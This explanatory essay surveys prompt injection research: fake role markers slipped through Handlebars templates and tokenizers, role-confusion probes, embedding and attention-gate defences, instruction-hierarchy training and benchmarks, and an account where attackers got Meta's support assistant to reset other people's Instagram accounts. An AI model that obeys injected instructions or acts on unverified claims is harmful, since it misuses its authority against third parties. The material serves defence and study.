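In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers not to rely on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can highlight which text is data, and providers can train models to give instructions priority, but he describes both as attempts to overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one.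 He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone can trick into misusing its powers, and limiting the damage it can do.

David C also points out that SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and became rare only after years of breaches led to better defaults. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers add language models to most applications without planning for prompt injection.

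His argument shows that the model has no built-in guarantee. It doesn't show how often separation fails, which varies greatly between models.

Parameterised queries also solve an easier problem, because a book title is only ever a value, whereas the assistant has to follow some of what the customer types. Even a perfect record of who wrote each token would not determine which of the customer's instructions the model should follow.

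### User text that passes for a role marker

Some failures to keep the user's text apart are ordinary coding errors. Many developers build prompts with a template engine, a program that fills the blanks in a prepared text. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (June 2026) studied one such engine, Handlebars. It is the default format for prompt templates in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications.

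Handlebars can insert text into a template unchanged, or it can first "escape" the text by rewriting characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets. If the developer chooses to insert the text unchanged, whoever supplies it can include a role marker. The finished prompt then appears to contain a new turn from someone with more authority.

Escaping is the default, but it was designed for web pages, so it protects prompts unevenly. Rashidi examined six styles of role marker. Escaping disabled every marker in the three styles built from angle brackets and two-thirds of the markers in a mixed style. It had no effect on the two styles that use colons or heading signs.

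He then ran 5,760 trials on four models. In half of the attacks, the text in the blank told the model to abandon its task and print a code word. These are the success rates:

| Model | Raw insertion | Escaped insertion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The effect of escaping is clearest in GPT-4o mini. With one of the angle-bracket styles, escaping reduced the attack's success rate from 56% to 12%. With colon labels, the attack succeeded every time, escaped or not. An instruction with no markers succeeded in about nine in ten trials, so removing the markers could not have made this model safe. The success rate depended much more on the model than on the insertion used.

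Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message, and the markers reached the models as ordinary text. The danger is greater if the software converts them into genuine role tags, which have their own reserved token numbers. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) checked the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models in *Nameless Tokenization*. Every tokenizer converted a role marker typed in a user's message into the genuine token. A setting that developers often recommend as a fix left 56.6% of the tokenizers vulnerable, mainly because it did not cover the markers for tool calls and reasoning.

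The repair by Yang and colleagues handles the template and the messages separately. The software writes the template's role tags directly as token numbers. It passes the message text through an encoder that can't turn any string of characters into a reserved token, so a user can't create a genuine tag by typing it. This is the closest a prompt comes to a parameterised query. The repair barely changed the models' accuracy on harmless inputs, which was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without.

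The researchers then measured how much of the problem remained. They gave five models a simple task to perform on the text in a user message, such as deciding whether a review was positive. Each attack added the same instruction to that text and varied only the material before the instruction.

| Material before the instruction | Success, standard tokenizer | Success, repaired tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
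| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Imitation turns with misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Imitation turns with exact markers | 99.9% | 92.8% |

The misspelled markers never became real tags, but they still raised the success rate by about 30 points. Fixing the tokenizer lowered the success rate of the exact copies by only 7 points. Most of the advantage therefore came from text that only looked like the boundary between two turns.

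Repairing the tokenizer helped more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data. With that warning, the instruction alone succeeded 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Ministral-3-8B. With the exact markers, it still succeeded 98% and 99% of the time, respectively, and the repair reduced those rates to 50% and 23%. Developers who rely on such a warning therefore have good reason to repair the tokenizer too.

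The repair made one attack more successful. Without the warning, fake system messages succeeded 46.9% of the time with the standard tokenizer and 68.0% with the repaired one. This may be because the fake system message now stayed inside the user's turn, the text the model was responding to.

### Role probes

Text that only looks like a boundary can work as one if the model judges who is speaking partly by style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for signs of this inside the model. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which also reflect the text before the token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something about a token from a weighted sum of its activations.

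In real conversations, each role's tag appears with its own style of writing. For example, text tagged as the model's reasoning also sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on conversations could learn to recognise either the tag or the style. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues wrapped passages of ordinary web text in five different tags in turn, for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply and tool output. Because the wording was identical under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. The probe takes a token's activations h and gives a probability for each of the five roles, such as p(reasoning | h).

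They then tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The conversation included the model's reasoning, and they ran it with three sets of tags.

| Tags in the conversation | Average score of the reasoning text as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as user text | 85% |

With the correct tags, the user's messages scored only 3% as reasoning and the model's replies 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. When all the text had user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that having a role's tag and sounding like that role produce much the same activations, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

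A broader test used 200 real conversations and four open-weight models. When the researchers put users' messages under a tool tag, the messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text and no more than 20% as tool output. The later a token came in the prompt, the lower it scored as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This could help explain why long system prompts lose priority.

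Ye and colleagues also report that an attack exploiting this confusion succeeded about 60% of the time against six models on which standard attacks almost never worked.

A user tag around the bookshop customer's message therefore doesn't stop the model from processing part of it as though it came from somewhere else. The fake retrieved passage that misled Gemini in the previous section may have worked this way.

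### What the probes leave open

The 85%, 83% and 85% figures come from one conversation with one model. The broader test covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The leading commercial models may represent roles more clearly, but outsiders can't probe them because their activations aren't public.

Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every style of marker that Rashidi tried, but this result doesn't show how it did so. The model may have tracked who wrote the text, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of attack. A model that only recognises familiar attacks may fail to resist a new one, and Ye and colleagues think that current defences mostly depend on such recognition.

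The linear probe has to divide its probability among five roles, so a score of 83% without tags means that the text resembled reasoning more than it resembled the other four. The score doesn't show that the model represents the text as its own writing, and information about the true source may survive in parts of the activations that the probe doesn't use.

Another probe did find such information. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell instructions from data, using prompts whose individual words didn't reveal which was which. In ordinary models, the classifier was reliable after several layers of processing. A model may therefore register both where text came from and what it sounds like. Neither kind of probe shows how much each of these affects the response.

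Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two other open-weight models and scored how closely text planted in a document resembled system text. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 82% of the time for Qwen3.6 and 80% for Gemma 4, where chance would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. The scores therefore track success only moderately, and a method that measured the model's attention did better. Gupta and Tembey warn that such signals may partly reflect differences in wording, length or source.

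The strongest evidence that role tags still matter comes from *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers kept the characters of a forged role marker fixed and changed only whether the model received them as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones. Ordinary tokens lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points in three of four model families. In the fourth, represented by Qwen3-8B, the difference was only 8 points, but it grew to 50 when the researchers prevented the model from reasoning first.

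These effects are much larger than the average of 7 points that Yang and colleagues found, but the experiments used different models and tasks, and Zhan and colleagues placed the markers in tool output rather than in a user's message. Together, the studies suggest that a genuine tag influences the model, and that the style of the text can strengthen or weaken that influence. The wording of a customer's message can therefore outweigh its label as evidence of who wrote it.

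### Building the labels into the model

Providers could try to fix this with more training. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training alone can't guarantee separation in a standard model. Such a model starts by converting each token into a vector, called an *embedding*. The word "refund" gets the same embedding whether the developer or the customer wrote it, so the embedding alone can't identify the author. Suppose half the text is trusted and half is not. The lowest possible error rate in guessing the source of a representation is

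P = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if trusted and untrusted text have identical distributions to 1 if they never overlap. With TV = 0.99, even the best possible guesser is wrong once in 200 cases.

This argument is weakest where it moves from single words to words in context. Later layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the role tags, and could in principle separate the two distributions completely, but Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. Their result also rules out a guarantee without showing that failures are common. It does not apply to designs that enforce the separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or strict limits on which tokens can influence which.

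Several recent designs give the model a label that the text can't forge. Zverev and colleagues use a different embedding for each token depending on whether the application has marked it as instruction or data. They split a data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The model therefore receives different vectors for "refund" in a document and "refund" in an instruction, starting at the first layer.

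The separation test placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored well if it followed the instruction only when it appeared in the instruction part. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 points across six models. It also reduced the average success rate of attacks hidden in text from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test. The gains were smaller against direct attacks by users, where success rates fell by about 9 points on two tests and 3 points on a third, and didn't change on a fourth. None of these models had safety training, so their overall failure rates were high.

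In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a gate to each of the model's attention heads, the units that weigh earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. The gate can reduce the weight of untrusted text. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two tokens, one trusted and one not. If the gate multiplies the untrusted token's weight by 0.1, the trusted token ends up with 91% of their combined weight and the untrusted one with 9%.

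Shilov and colleagues tested the gates on GPT-OSS-20B with attacks that another model had learned to write by trial and error. The best attack succeeded 97% of the time on the unprotected model, 85% on a version trained to ignore instructions in data, and 10% on the version with gates. They also repeated the role probes. With the gates, the probes identified tool output more accurately from the model's activations, and planted instructions looked less like user text. The confusion Ye and colleagues found is therefore not inherent to language models.

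But these results are for text planted by third parties. The system prompt and the user's message usually both count as trusted. The gates treat all trusted text alike, so they can't give the bookshop's refund rules priority over a customer's request to ignore them.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give the developer and the user different labels, and their training encourages a stronger signal for the developer's label. Their design reduced the success rate of attacks in outside data to nearly zero on most tests by suppressing attention to that data. They deliberately left attention to the user's text unrestricted.

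A developer could also mark the user's message as untrusted. This suits an application with one fixed task, such as sorting complaints, where the message is only material to process. Yang and colleagues tested a model of this kind that used the rotation method. None of their four attacks succeeded more than 0.3% of the time, whereas one had succeeded 98% of the time on the same model without the rotation. But the rotation also lowered accuracy on harmless inputs from 86.1% to 74.7%.

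The bookshop's assistant can't treat the customer's message only as data, because it has to act on requests to look up an order or reply in Spanish. It should refuse a request to skip the order check, but that request arrives under the same user label as the others.

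## Whether the developer's instructions prevail over the user's

Model providers try to settle which of a user's requests a model should follow by training it on an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text returned by tools. The argument that a well-built prompt protects itself depends on the model following this hierarchy and on 1,800 harmless tokens being able to outweigh 40 harmful ones.

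### What the rule requires

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define OpenAI's current version of the rule as a procedure. It has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. The system level carries OpenAI's own rules, and the developer level carries the system prompt. The procedure starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses. The instructions at each level i allow some set of responses Cᵢ. Working down from the top level,

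Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The bookshop assistant's developer tells it not to promise a refund before checking the order. If a customer asks for Spanish, the assistant can reply in Spanish and still follow that rule. If the customer asks it to skip the check, it can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the customer's request.

Read literally, the formula treats everything the user wants as one set, so a customer who asked for both things in one message would get neither. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting messages into single instructions. A program then looks for the set with the greatest total weight in which no two instructions contradict each other. An instruction at level A, counting from 0 at the top, has weight b^(K−A), where K is the number of levels and b is a large number.

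With three levels and b = 10, a system instruction weighs 1,000 and a user instruction weighs 100. Suppose the system prompt requires an order check, and the user asks the program to skip the check and reply in Spanish. Keeping the check and replying in Spanish scores 1,100, while skipping it and replying in Spanish scores 200, so the program drops only the request to skip the check. b has to be large enough that a user can't outweigh a system instruction by adding more instructions.

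No such program runs inside an ordinary chat model. The provider has to train the model to behave as if one did.

### How providers train it

The idea that a model should defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict came from OpenAI. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, a problem that operating systems solved with levels of access. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the original method as having three levels. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on made-up conflicts, first with examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer.

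Guo and colleagues replaced the human judgement with code. Each of their training tasks pairs a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a short program that checks whether a response obeyed it. The user's message is left blank for a second model, which has no safety guardrails, to fill in. This attacker tries a message on the model being trained, sees whether it worked, and revises it until it runs out of tries. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and the training reinforces the answers that pass the check. Because the attacker always tests its messages on the latest version of the model, its attacks become harder to resist as training goes on.

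A model could pass most of these checks by refusing whenever the word "password" appears. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the developer has said is not confidential. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

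The full training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a set of conversations where users contradicted developers, its score rose from 83% to 95%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Later work suggests that this training still leaves a gap. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into its goal, such as summarising a paper, and constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no conflicts between two goals, so they wrote 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user's message each give an instruction for processing the other. For example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags,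 while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's sentence without obeying it.

The researchers divided each model's score under conflict by its score without one. Training on these examples raised that fraction by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, two small open-weight models, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. The training examples treat the user's message only as material to process, which would be wrong for the bookshop, but the improvement carried over to tests with realistic rules and tools. In a few cases the models did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers regard as a sign of overdefence.

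### How often the system prompt wins

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) provide the broadest recent test in *IH-BENCHMARK*. They wrote 499 scenarios in which a user's message conflicts with a rule in the system prompt, and ran each five times on 32 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. A response passes if it follows the system prompt's rule.

The average pass rate was 84.6%. The researchers also ran scenarios with the same system prompt rule but a compatible user message in place of the conflicting one, much as the swap test does. Models passed 96.6% of these, so the conflicting message seems to account for about 12 percentage points of the failures.

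| Model | Conflicting message | Compatible message | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 99.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 97.2% | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 86.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 94.8% | 34.4 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4% | 90.8% | 34.4 |
| Mean of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 96.6% | 12.0 |

The developer's instructions usually prevail, but how often depends heavily on the model. With the best models, they nearly always prevail. Qwen 3 235B followed the rules less reliably when users challenged them, but a developer who tested it only on cooperative customers would not notice, because it followed them almost perfectly when unchallenged.

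The type of rule also matters:

| Type of rule | Mean compliance |
|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Permitted details in a tool call | 91.5% |
| Format, wording and language | 84.5% |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% |
| Limits on disclosing information | 82.0% |
| Permitted tools | 71.0% |

Models were good at staying on topic, which is probably the rule that developers write most often. They were worst at following rules against using tools. They complied 89.5% of the time when the system prompt forbade one named tool, but only 53.2% when it forbade every tool. If the bookshop's developer wanted to switch off refunds and order lookups during a stock count, a sentence in the system prompt would be a poor way to do it. Stronger models followed these rules better, and GPT 5.4 with medium reasoning followed all of them.

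A user's request can conflict with a developer's rule without openly challenging it. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, the system prompt forbids the word "example". A direct request asks the model to say the word, and an indirect one asks what "e.g." means. Average compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones. The gap was wider for some models, such as Grok 4.20 with reasoning, which fell from 96.3% to 86.3%. Qwen 3 235B did slightly better with indirect requests.

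The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security vendor that benefits if developers worry about prompt injection, but GPT 5.4's score of 98.3% makes it unlikely that they designed the benchmark to exaggerate the problem. A more important limitation is that the messages are fixed and each scenario has only one user turn, whereas a real attacker can adapt. Guo and colleagues report that people who could keep revising their attacks on the retrained GPT-5 Mini succeeded on 11.7% of their tasks, after an average of 52 attempts per task.

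The benchmark also doesn't include the newest models. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models may do better on the same scenarios. But high scores with two levels of privilege don't guarantee high scores with more. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test with many levels, on which the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, despite a reported score above 99% on conventional two-level tests. The bookshop's chat takes instructions only from a developer and a customer, so the two-level results are more relevant here.

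### Hardened system prompts

A developer who can't retrain the model can still rewrite the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues compared three versions of each rule on 99 scenarios with direct requests. The first stated the rule plainly. The second also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule and closed off workarounds such as encoding the forbidden text. These additions raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's score rose from 33.1% to 70.6%.

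The third version also gave the model a scripted refusal, and average compliance was 85.0%. To comply, a response now had to keep the original rule and also give the refusal as written, so this average doesn't mean that the strictest wording made models break more rules. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, perhaps because it refused in its own words, which would be a minor fault for most shops.

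Hardening helps least when the model has already been trained to follow the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues tested several measures, including stating the hierarchy in the system prompt and repeating the developer's instruction after the user's message. Most of these measures made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust. After the hierarchy training, they added little robustness or even reduced it, and they lowered the model's performance on other tasks.

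A rule such as "never say this word" is also easy to apply, because the model doesn't have to judge whether the request is harmful. Toxic input often does require judgement, and clearer instructions seem to help less with that. In November 2026, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under many different system prompts. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests it refuses, they calculate

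d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means only that it is more willing to refuse.

When precise conditions and a default for doubtful cases replaced a vague instruction in the system prompt, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363. The change in d′, from 2.36 to 2.41, was not statistically significant. With the average values for the vague prompt, a model would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With those for the precise prompt, it would refuse about 80% and 5.8%. Suppose 1,000 customers write to the bookshop and ten of them want something harmful. With the precise prompt, the model would refuse an average of 0.5 more harmful requests and about 12 more harmless ones.

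The safe requests in this test were chosen to look dangerous, so a real shop would turn away far fewer people. The test also included newer models than IH-Benchmark did, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but each of these answered only 28 to 30 requests. A small model first classified the responses, and one human checker agreed with the final labels 69% of the time. The result is still a good reason to test a hardened prompt on ordinary customers as well as hostile ones.

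### Models that favour the user

IH-Benchmark shows how often the system prompt prevails, but a rule might prevail because of its wording or position rather than because it came from the developer. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (August 2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the system message. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON, a data format, and answering in plain prose. When given only one instruction from a pair, all eight models they tested followed it at least 94% of the time.

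The researchers first put one instruction in the system message and another in the user's message. They then moved the first instruction into the user's message, ahead of the second. If a model follows the first instruction 80% of the time when it is in the system message and 60% of the time when it is in the user's message, putting it in the system message raises compliance by 20 percentage points.

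| Model | Effect of using the system message, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 |

Three models followed an instruction more often when it came from the system message than when it came from the user, two showed almost no difference, and three followed it less often. Gemma-3-27B gave the system message no priority because its chat template has no system role and inserts the developer's text into the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the larger models gave the system message more priority.

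Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts. The best linear probe, trained on the model's activations just before it began to respond, predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how they were worded reached 80%, so the activations contain further information about the outcome.

This doesn't show that the model represents the developer as having more authority and then disregards it. Any model that sometimes follows the system instruction and sometimes the user's has to differ internally between the two cases, and the probe may only detect a choice already under way. A second experiment tested whether changing the activations would change the choice. The researchers averaged the directions found by four probes and added the average to the activations at the model's twelfth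 layer. Among coherent responses, the share that followed the system instruction rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

Llama-3.1-8B has therefore learned a way to follow the system message but rarely uses it. But the experiment covered only four pairs of instructions, and in two of the eight arrangements the change had no effect. Stronger changes made some answers repetitive or strange. The direction that best predicted the outcome was also poor at changing it, reaching only 15.6%. An application developer who buys access through a provider normally can't edit activations.

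The effect of the developer's wording also varied by model. Stating in the system prompt that it had absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the user told the model to disregard earlier instructions, both Llama models followed the system instruction no more than 2% of the time.

### Forty tokens against 1,800

Surrounding the user's message with a lot of harmless text also doesn't necessarily limit its influence, because models don't average their input evenly. The bookshop's customer wrote only 40 of the 1,840 tokens, or 2.2%, but the customer's influence on the output can be greater than that share.

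Each attention head in the model gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. If token i has score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The weights add up to 1, and because of the exponential, a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. Here is a toy calculation with invented scores. Suppose that each of the customer's 40 tokens scores 5 and each of the other 1,800 scores 0. Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0) is 1, the customer's share of the weight is

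(40 × 148.4) / (40 × 148.4 + 1,800 × 1) = 5,936 / 7,736 ≈ 77%.

The customer's tokens would reach half the weight with a score of only 3.8. Adding harmless text reduces their share slowly. With 3,600 other tokens instead of 1,800, the customer's tokens still get 62% of the weight. Bringing their share down to 2.2% would take about 267,000 harmless tokens.

A real model has many heads in many layers, and each gives different scores. A token's influence on the response also depends on what information the head passes on, not just on the attention weight. The calculation shows only that a small share of the tokens can receive most of the weight. Training is likely to make the model score a customer's question highly, because it can't answer the question otherwise.

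A second problem with the argument from bulk is that harmless text counteracts a harmful instruction only if it bears on the same matter. The bookshop's prompt has 900 tokens about returns, damaged goods and postage. If a customer asks for an insulting poem about a member of staff, none of those tokens gives the model a reason to refuse, whereas a single sentence forbidding insults would.

### Order and surrounding text

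An instruction's position might decide whether it prevails in a conflict, if the amount of text doesn't. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of conflicting instructions fixed and changed where they appeared. They tested 14 open-weight models from three families, most of them with reasoning both on and off, and scored nearly 1.9 million responses.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, responses followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, responses followed the first one between 23% and 63% of the time, and in most configurations they followed the later one more often. These percentages count only responses that followed one of the competing instructions.

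This complicates the August results. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared an instruction in the system message with the same instruction at the start of a shared user message, where it has the advantage of being first. Some models may have seemed to favour the user only because separating the two instructions removed that advantage.

Developers usually put their policy in the first message and the customer's input in the last. The table shows how often the model followed a policy at the start of the system message instead of a later, conflicting instruction from a user, a tool result or a saved note.

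| Model family | Policy's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developers above users, which probably explains much of its lead, although the model families also differ in other ways. The gpt-oss models sometimes took no action. If those responses count as losses for the policy, the policy's share falls to 35% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. For a shop trying to prevent forbidden refunds, however, doing nothing would often be acceptable.

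Moving the policy to the end raised its share by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss, though it still exceeded half in only three of ten Qwen 3 configurations. This may help explain why resending the policy just before an attack made no useful difference in TACT-Bench, where the customer's message still came last. Some software doesn't allow the policy to go last. Qwen 3.5's chat template, for example, rejects a system message that doesn't come first.

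When a task required calling a tool or writing a file, the model surprisingly followed a policy less often if it was at the start of the system message than if the same words were at the start of a labelled user message. The difference was 6 to 49 points and appeared in every configuration. This may be because the chat templates put the tool descriptions in the system turn, next to the policy. The experiment can't separate the effect of the nearby text from the effect of the message's role.

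Laddha and colleagues also tested the effect of surrounding text directly, by placing the competing instructions inside realistic material, such as a developer's prompt of about 200 words. With the added text, the developer's policy prevailed less often on the gpt-oss models, by 15 to 30 points. On the Qwen models, it prevailed more often in some cases and less often in others. In this test, then, harmless text did not reliably protect the developer's policy, and sometimes weakened it instead of the user's request. The number of instructions in the prompt had no consistent effect, but that comparison used only ten sets of instructions.

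These tests mostly use one-line instructions about ordinary software tasks, and hosted commercial models may handle them better. They still give a developer reason to keep the system prompt short and to test the refund rule in the full prompt, with all its policies and tool descriptions. The responses may not reveal a problem, since by a keyword count, at most 2.9% of those that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

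### Messages that conflict with no instruction

A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would still give many contaminated responses. The hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when two conflict, and much toxic or false input contains no conflicting instruction.

The procedure that Guo and colleagues define still allows a response that tells the man where to send last winter's atlas, even though he asks "since you accept returns for a year", because the developer never told the assistant to withhold the address. It also allows the agent's response to the airline passenger who lied about having insurance, because the agent believed him and applied the developer's rule to a false fact.

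Retrieved text makes this harder, because the hierarchy ranks it low. OpenAI's version puts tool output below the user's messages. Yang and colleagues put documents and tool output on the lowest level, and let the model use product information from a tool only if it doesn't conflict with system or user instructions. These rankings protect users from instructions hidden in web pages. But if the bookshop's 30-day limit appears only in a retrieved passage, and a customer tells the assistant to treat returns as open for a year, a model that applied the ranking mechanically would follow the customer's instruction. The developer can prevent this by putting the limit in the system prompt, or by saying there that the retrieved policy is binding.

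The hierarchy also doesn't help when toxic input conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction. A customer who swears at the assistant for ten minutes hasn't told it to do anything, and a request for a cruel joke breaks no rule unless the provider or the developer has made one. If xAI's account is right, the developer itself had instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the thread in July 2025, so following the hierarchy more faithfully would not have made the replies less hateful.

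Developers can close part of this gap by writing the missing rule, so that a harmful request creates a conflict the model has learned to resolve. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, the retrained GPT-5 Mini produced unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original model. Such a rule is much harder to write for falsehoods, because the developer would have to anticipate what customers will get wrong or make up.

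## When a contaminated prompt controls accounts and databases

The bookshop can apologise if its assistant writes an insulting poem, but if the assistant refunds another customer's order to a stranger's card, money has moved and the victim never took part in the conversation. The model only produces text in both cases, but for the refund, the application treats part of that text as a tool call and runs the function.

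A tool call consists of a function's name and values such as an order number and a card to refund. The application passes these to the payment system using the shop's credentials, because the customer has none. The payment system receives a valid request from the shop but not the conversation that led to it.

*When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), an analysis by the software security company JFrog, calls an injection "isolated" if the model isn't connected to anything that can act on its output, and "integrated" if the model's output leads directly to commands or decisions. A shop that gives its assistant a refund function can turn an isolated injection into an integrated one, even if the system prompt stays the same.

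### A compiler that overwrote the billing records

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into misusing its powers. The term dates from 1988, when Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the files there, which included the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, not the user's, so the compiler overwrote the records.

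Hardy explains why a check inside the compiler would not have solved the problem. Users had good reasons to name files in other directories, so the compiler couldn't reject all such files. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but somebody would have had to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, with no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen logical operators.

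He preferred a *capability*, a reference that both identifies something and carries permission to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without permission to change the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them.

The bookshop's assistant also has authority from two sources. It looks up orders on the customer's behalf and issues refunds on the shop's authority. If the refund function accepts any order number, a customer can supply someone else's. Hardy's compiler had the same kind of flaw without a language model. A model adds to the danger because the user's words also influence which function it calls, and when.

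### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched an AI support assistant to resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook, and Meta planned to extend these actions to Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in. According to Meta's product page, the assistant can also change contact information.

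Attackers used Meta's AI assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker made his connection appear to come from the account holder's area, started a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. He asked it to link the account to his own email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and he used the code to reset the password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that the request in the video was short and polite. The attacker claimed the account was his, but he didn't imitate a system message or tell the model to ignore its instructions.

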